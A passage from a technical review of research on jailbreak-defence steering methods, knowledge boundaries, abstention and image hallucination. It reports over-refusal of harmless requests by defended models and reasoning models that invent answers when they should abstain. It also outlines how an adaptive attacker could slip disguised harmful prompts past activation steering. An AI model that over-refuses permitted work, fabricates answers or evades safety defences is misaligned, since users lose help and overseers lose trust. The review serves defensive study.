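The columns of $H_m$ are activations on harmful prompts, and $r\mathbf{1}^T$ is the refusal vector repeated once for each prompt. The $\alpha$ term keeps the matrix small. This is nearly the same problem that AlphaEdit solves, with these activations in place of the new facts' keys and the refusal vector in place of the desired change in output.

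Suppose that harmless activations lie along $(1,0)$, a typical harmful one is $(1,1)$, and the refusal vector is $(2,1)$. $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. If we ignore the size penalty, the solution is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A harmless activation such as $(3,0)$ gives $\Delta h = (0,0)$, so the model behaves as before. The harmful activation $(1,1)$ gives $(2,1)$, the full refusal vector. A new jailbreak at $(1, 0.2)$ gives $(0.4, 0.2)$, a fifth of that vector, which may not be enough to make the model refuse. An unusual harmless prompt with the same activation would get the same push, because the change depends only on the activation. The protection therefore depends on how well harmful and harmless activations are separated.

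It also depends on the sample of harmless prompts. If the sample is too small, $P$ fails to exclude directions that ordinary requests use. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies null-space steering to models that read images, and reports that scores on harmless tasks rise steadily as the sample grows. AlphaEdit depended in the same way on its sample of Wikipedia facts.

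AlphaSteer blocks most jailbreak prompts but still refuses some harmless requests. According to a comparison in *TERM* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, AlphaSteer blocked an average of 98.83 per cent of prompts from six types of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B. On XSTest, it wrongly refused 4.4 per cent of harmless requests on Qwen2.5-7B, 8.8 per cent on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 20.8 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. TERM wrongly refused 1.2, 1.2 and 5.2 per cent respectively, and blocked almost as many jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-7B (98.33 per cent). The comparison appears to use AlphaSteer's published scores rather than a fresh run, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

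AlphaSteer's results cannot be compared directly with those of AdaSteer, which averages a lower 92.0 on the same six types of attack on Qwen2.5. The two papers report different scores for the same undefended models, so their prompts, settings or grading differ.

### New attacks and competing methods

The most serious objection to this kind of defence is that it learns from known attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that existing steering methods depend on a small, fixed training set while real jailbreaks keep changing. Its method needs no jailbreak examples. It starts with harmful requests that the model refuses, uses them to simulate jailbroken activations, and trains a steering function to push those activations back towards refusal. The attack success rate was mostly below 5 per cent across three models and six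 families of jailbreak.

AdaSteer takes its directions from plain harmful requests and was tuned on four popular hand-written jailbreak prompts, none of which appeared in the test. It still worked against ciphers and translated requests, which look very different from those prompts. The tuning and test data were not fully separate, because AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, was used for both the directions and the test attacks. This overlap probably matters little, with at most 15 answered requests per model.

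Zhao and colleagues do not report a harder test in which the attacker searches for prompts that defeat the defended model, as a real attacker with access to the system could. A harmful prompt that the model represents as harmless could escape both methods, since AdaSteer would steer the model towards compliance and AlphaSteer would barely steer it at all.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), object that AlphaSteer has too many numbers to learn. If an activation has $D$ entries, the matrix has $D^2$, which is nearly 17 million per layer for an activation of length 4,096. They expect it to overfit when training data are scarce. DSAS instead trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate the probability $g(h)$ that a token's activation comes from undesired text. It then mixes the original activation with the output of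 any existing steering method $T$:

$$h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

When the classifier is confident that the text is harmless, $g$ is near zero and the activation hardly changes.

The comparison with AlphaSteer measured toxic language in the models' output. Each method reduced toxicity as far as it could without raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by more than 5 per cent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer cut toxicity from 29.39 to 16.32 per cent, while DSAS combined with a simple difference-of-averages vector cut it to 9.79. The same combination also did better on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.48 per cent against AlphaSteer's 6.89. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one version of DSAS did slightly worse than AlphaSteer, at 11.79 per cent against 11.42, but the other versions did better.

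This is good evidence that a small classifier can be used to decide when to steer, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because toxic language is often recognisable from individual words, while jailbreaks are designed to hide the harmful request. The DSAS experiments also focus on very small training sets, with 32 sentences of each kind, which puts a large matrix at a disadvantage.

All of these experiments used small models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AdaSteer on models with more than 30 billion weights, and none of the models they tested is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model might abandon a refusal partway through its reasoning, or recognise a disguised request that a smaller model would miss. Results on models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion weights do not show which effect would be stronger.

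### Safety Patching and DNAlign

Chua has also worked on repairing a model's safety after it has been trained. Safety Patching, from May 2024, came before both steering methods. Chua wrote it with Weixiang Zhao, Yulin Hu, Zhuojun Li, Yang Deng, Yanyan Zhao and Bing Qin. They used harmful data to derive two changes to the weights, one to strengthen refusal and one to reduce over-refusal, and merged both into the model. AdaSteer has the same two aims but doesn't change the weights.

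A newer method, presented in *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), returns to intervening while the model is in use. It treats text generation as a system that a controller can nudge at every step. Chua is the last of the paper's nine authors. Jisheng Dang, now at Lanzhou University, was a research fellow under Chua at NExT++.

Before the model produces each token, DNAlign adds a correction to the model's last activation and to its stored record of the preceding text. A small network, trained on human preference data, estimates how good the eventual answer will be. DNAlign adjusts the correction in 100 small steps to raise this estimate, with a penalty for large corrections. It then uses a projection matrix built from 20,000 neutral prompts to make the correction orthogonal to the main directions in the model's representations of those prompts.

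This gives a weaker mathematical guarantee than AlphaSteer, although Dang and colleagues say that it keeps the correction from altering neutral content. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix, and the product is zero for a protected activation. DNAlign adds an orthogonal vector, which still changes the activation. If the protected activation is $(1,0)$ and the correction is $(0,5)$, the model ends up with $(1,5)$. The projection preserves the first coordinate, but it doesn't prevent the change in the second from affecting the answer. In practice, the size penalty and the preference network may provide much of the protection for ordinary answers.

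The main measure is the score from UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On a set of mixed harmful and harmless prompts, DNAlign raised the average score of Vicuna-7B from 0.14 to 1.23, compared with 0.96 for RE-Control, an earlier method that also treats generation as a control problem. It raised the score of Qwen-7B from 0.55 to 0.94, compared with 0.72 for RE-Control. The paper also reports a gain of 229.4 per cent on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about toxic language, but a percentage gain means little because the reward score has no natural zero.

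UltraRM-13B also supplied the rewards for training DNAlign's network, so the method was trained to raise the same scores used to evaluate it. When a different model rated overall quality from 1 to 10, the gains were smaller, from 5.36 to 6.16 on Vicuna and from 7.15 to 7.38 on Qwen. Its ratings fell slightly on some sets of harmless prompts. The experiments did not include the jailbreaks used to test AdaSteer and AlphaSteer or measure how often the model refused.

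DNAlign is also slow when it handles one prompt at a time. A run of 1,000 prompts on Qwen-7B took 124 minutes instead of 51. In batches of ten, the run took 12.4 minutes instead of 10.6.

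## Recognising what a model does not know or cannot see

A model sometimes has to decline a harmless question because it lacks the answer, or because nobody has one. This differs from refusing a harmful request, and *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, gives models separate codes for the two. Chua's work in this area concerns where a model's knowledge ends and what the model should do beyond that point.

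### Four types of knowledge

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Moxin Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey with Chua as the last of eight authors, tries to define this knowledge boundary. It draws three boundaries, one inside another. The innermost, called the outward boundary, contains what a model gets right on every phrasing that a researcher tests. The wider parametric boundary contains everything stored in the weights, which at least one phrasing can bring out. The universal boundary contains everything that humans know.

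For one piece of knowledge, let $Q$ be all the question–answer pairs that express it and $\hat Q$ the pairs that a researcher tests. The model gives the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ with probability $p(a\mid q)$, and the answer counts as known if this exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The boundaries then separate four types of knowledge:

| Type | Condition | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known: right on every tested phrasing | $p(a\mid q)>\epsilon$ for all pairs in $\hat Q$ | What is the capital of France? |
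| Prompt-sensitive known: right on some phrasings only | $p(a\mid q)>\epsilon$ for some pair in $Q$, but $p(a\mid q)<\epsilon$ for some pair in $\hat Q$ | My teacher says Dickens wrote *Middlemarch*. Who wrote it? |
| Model-specific unknown: humans know it, the model does not | $p(a\mid q)<\epsilon$ for all pairs in $Q$ | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Model-agnostic unknown: nobody knows it | $Q=\emptyset$ | How many people will be alive in 2200? |

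Prompt-sensitive knowledge is already in the weights. To draw it out, a user can reword the prompt or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a developer can steer the activations in a direction associated with true statements. A fact that the model lacks has to come from a search, further training or an edit such as AlphaEdit's. If nobody knows the answer, none of these methods helps, and the model should decline or ask the user a question. Moxin Li and colleagues criticise existing methods for teaching models to decline because they do not distinguish what the model doesn't know from what nobody knows. A model trained that way may decline the question about yesterday's match, which a search would have settled.

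### Problems with the definitions

One correct answer shows that a fact lies inside the parametric boundary, but wrong answers cannot prove that it lies outside, because an untried phrasing might still work. Even after 50 failures, a researcher cannot tell whether the model needs a better prompt or a new fact. The outward boundary also depends on which phrasings the tester chooses. Adding one difficult phrasing to the test set $\hat Q$ can reclassify knowledge from prompt-agnostic to prompt-sensitive without any change in the model.

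A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and a model answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question with probability 0.7. It passes "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and any rewording whose correct answer is "yes", so under the definition it counts as knowing a fact it may not know. Asking whether Sydney is the capital would reveal the problem, because the model would again answer "yes" with probability 0.7.

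Moxin Li and colleagues also define the whole set of knowledge as what humans know, yet one of its four types is knowledge that humans do not have. Taken literally, the definitions make that type empty. The formulas also fail when $Q$ is empty, because a condition on "all pairs" holds automatically if there are no pairs. A question that nobody can answer would then count as both prompt-agnostic known and model-specific unknown. Li and colleagues do state in the survey's text that $Q$ must be non-empty for model-specific unknowns, but they omit this from the formula.

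These slips are easy to repair. The whole set could include open questions, and the other three types could require at least one pair. The survey also puts ambiguous questions among the things nobody knows, which is harder to justify because a question like "When did he land on the moon?" has a well-known answer once the user says who "he" is.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, try to find the boundary by experiment, in work that does not involve Chua. A larger model puts questions to a smaller one and learns, by reinforcement learning, which questions change the entropy of its answers. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words $w$:

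$$E=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

Wang and Lu count a question as inside the boundary if the answer's entropy is 40 or less and beyond it at 170 or more. Only about 20 per cent of more than 2,000 responses fell in between. But their sample questions suggest that entropy often measures something other than ignorance. "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" scores 205.71 and so counts as beyond the boundary, although even a small model could give several of its many reasonable answers. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token cannot exceed 16, even in bits, so the scores presumably add up over the whole answer and rise with its length. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scores 26.63 and so counts as known, but Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so the model's confidence does not show that its answer was right.

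### Self-Align

*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), with Chua as the last of five authors, presents Self-Align, a method that trains a model to explain why a question has no answer instead of inventing one. The paper uses four classes of question. Incomplete questions lack a necessary detail, futuristic ones ask about things yet to happen, incorrect ones rest on a false assumption, and ambiguous ones have more than one meaning.

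The researchers wrote only 20 examples by hand, five per class. Each pairs an ordinary question with an unanswerable version. One ordinary question asks what fruit is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, and its unanswerable version asks what animal is there. With these examples in the prompt, the model rewrites 5,568 ordinary questions. It then responds to each new question, given the original question and an instruction that states what is wrong, such as that the question is incorrect, because explaining a known fault is easier than spotting one. Fine-tuning uses the new questions and responses without this instruction, so the model learns to explain the problem unaided.

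Before fine-tuning, the model filters its own data by scoring how far each new question and response differ in meaning from the original pair, and Deng and colleagues keep those that score above 80. They chose this comparison because a model that cannot recognise unanswerable questions cannot be trusted to grade them. The filter could let through a rewritten question that changes the subject and still has an answer. The researchers consider this unlikely, and in their tests the filter did better than no filter or one based on written quality rules. They repeated the process three times.

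They tested two models with 7 billion weights on two sets of 320 questions, the existing QnotA and their own KUQP. In the detection task, the model had to say whether a question was answerable, and in the classification task it had to name the question's class. The scores are F1, which takes into account both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result.

| Model | Test set | Detection, before → after | Classification, before → after |
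|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | QnotA | 0.547 → 0.679 | 0.076 → 0.436 |
| | KUQP | 0.716 → 0.792 | 0.129 → 0.449 |
| LLaMA-2 | QnotA | 0.430 → 0.626 | 0.305 → 0.398 |
| | KUQP | 0.330 → 0.736 | 0.309 → 0.403 |

Self-Align had the best average in every comparison. Deng and colleagues say that it beat the untrained model on every class, but Vicuna's detection score for incorrect questions in QnotA fell from 0.639 to 0.572. Even after training, the models named the right class only about half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

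The remaining task was to write a full response, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Self-Align's responses to the untrained model's in 55 to 60 per cent of comparisons. Self-Align also raised human raters' average helpfulness score for Vicuna's responses from 0.71 to 1.24. The score was 1.95 for questions about the future but only 0.40 for ambiguous ones, perhaps because telling users that a question is ambiguous still leaves them without an answer.

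### Later work on declining to answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion weights made almost no difference to how often it declined to answer when it should. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without it. When the researchers removed necessary information from maths problems, reasoning models often made up the missing part and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

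The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *Twin Worlds* (August 2026) still reports that large models often answer when they should decline, though it bases this claim partly on AbstentionBench.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still answer unsolvable ones. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) finds a similar signal, which separates known from unknown questions, in the middle and upper-middle layers. If models already have this signal, training may only need to connect it to their answers.

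Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, try to do this with reinforcement learning. Their aim is close to Self-Align's, but they reward a model with 3 billion weights for its answers directly:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong or missing explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
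| "I don't know", with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model would get it right half the time if it were answerable. Guessing earns $0.5(1-u)$ on average. Declining with a correct explanation earns $u-(1-u)$, which is better once $u$ passes 0.6. Declining without a correct explanation is better than guessing only once $u$ passes 0.83, so the reward encourages the model to work out what is missing.

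The training also has the side effect of encouraging guesses. When a question has an answer that the model does not know, a wrong guess loses no points, but "I don't know" loses one. The model therefore learns to decline questions that nobody can answer, but to guess when it does not know an answer that exists. It treats the survey's two kinds of unknown differently, but guessing is the wrong response to the model-specific kind. Liang and colleagues report that their model handles unanswerable questions about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

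Questions about invented things avoid one weakness in the survey's definitions, because a researcher can be sure the model never learned the answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses such questions and finds that a model's behaviour on them reliably predicts its behaviour on real but rare concepts.

### Asking what the user means

When a question is ambiguous, the natural response is to ask the user what they meant. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models do this well, using a benchmark of about 12,000 clear and ambiguous questions. Yang Deng and Wenqiang Lei are among the nine authors, and Chua is the last. The eight types of ambiguity include terms with two meanings ("source of the Nile" is also the name of a board game), pronouns without a referent, and missing details such as a time or place.

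ChatGPT did best of the five models, but its average accuracy in telling clear questions from ambiguous ones was only 54.25 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. When the prompt contained no examples, reasoning step by step raised its accuracy from 54.34 to 57.38 per cent. Human judges found about half of its clarifying questions helpful. When the missing detail was a person, time, place or similar element, over half of the failed questions that Zhang and colleagues examined asked about the wrong thing.

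These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and some of the labels are debatable. "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" is labelled ambiguous because it leaves out her tastes, but many people would rather get a few suggestions than a question. Deng, Lei, Liao and Chua have also worked more broadly on proactive agents, which take the initiative in a conversation, for instance by steering it towards a goal.

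### Models that misreport images

A model that reads images can give a wrong answer even when the image shows the right one. It may describe a person in an empty street, for example, because streets usually have people in them. Chua has co-written two papers on reducing such errors.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used human corrections in *RLHF-V*. Chua is the last of eleven authors. According to the paper's contribution note, Yuan Yao and Tianyu Yu designed the framework, and Chua and three others gave guidance and suggested improvements to the text.

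Annotators went through answers to 1,400 prompts and rewrote only the parts that did not match the image. The answers averaged 64 words after correction, with 2.65 corrected segments each. The corrected answer $y_w$ and the original $y_l$ therefore differ mainly where the original was wrong. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

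where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Yu and colleagues modify it by giving each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged one. If 4 tokens out of 64 are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from a sixteenth to a quarter.

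Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the annotators with open models. Chua is fourteenth of the sixteen authors. The model in training answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads about 11:20. An image-reading model answers these questions, and training favours the answer with fewer rejected claims. The process ran for four rounds, each with 4,000 instructions.

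Human evaluators agreed with 96.7 per cent of the preferences produced by splitting the answers up, compared with 66.7 per cent when the labelling model graded whole answers. One risk is that an answer can avoid rejected claims by claiming less. The researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a long answer can still be vague.

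The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination. Object HalBench checks the objects a model mentions in image descriptions. For MHumanEval, people check 146 answers for all kinds of error.

| Model | Source of feedback | Object HalBench, before → after | MHumanEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin 13B (RLHF-V) | human corrections | 50.5 → 12.2 | 74.7 → 55.5 |
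| LLaVA 1.5 7B (RLAIF-V) | a larger open model | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B (RLAIF-V) | the model itself | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| GPT-4V | – | 13.6 | 45.9 |

The 34.8 per cent reduction in the RLHF-V abstract covers only hallucinated objects on MHumanEval, where the rate fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent. Across all types of error, the relative reduction was 25.7 per cent. Human corrections account for only part of this, because fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images had already lowered the overall rate to 65.1 per cent, half of the total improvement. Giving extra weight to corrected segments made little difference, as ordinary DPO reached 57.5 per cent without it, a gap of about three answers out of 146.

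RLAIF-V's most surprising result is that OmniLMM improved so much by checking its own claims. Answering a yes-or-no question about one detail is apparently easier than writing a full description, so the model can catch some of its own mistakes. Its answers were more trustworthy than GPT-4V's on most of the tests. On MMHal-Bench, however, it hallucinated in 32.3 per cent of answers, compared with 28.1 per cent for GPT-4V, and on the researchers' own benchmark it won only 28.3 per cent of overall comparisons with GPT-4V.

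GPT-4V dates from 2023, so these comparisons are weak evidence about current models. A later study, *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes GPT-4o, but it measures whether answers about images are correct and does not count hallucinations. To learn when a vision model should search for outside information, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question, scored them against the correct answer, and trained another model to predict from the question whether a search would help.

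On a mixed set of questions, this let Qwen-VL-Chat search about half as often and score 39.93, compared with 38.60 when it always searched and 34.44 when it never did. Searching helped with questions that need outside knowledge, and GPT-4o's score on the English part of one such test set rose from 45.41 to 50.93. But on Visual7W, where the answer is usually in the picture, searching every time lowered GPT-4o's score from 52.96 to 47.06.
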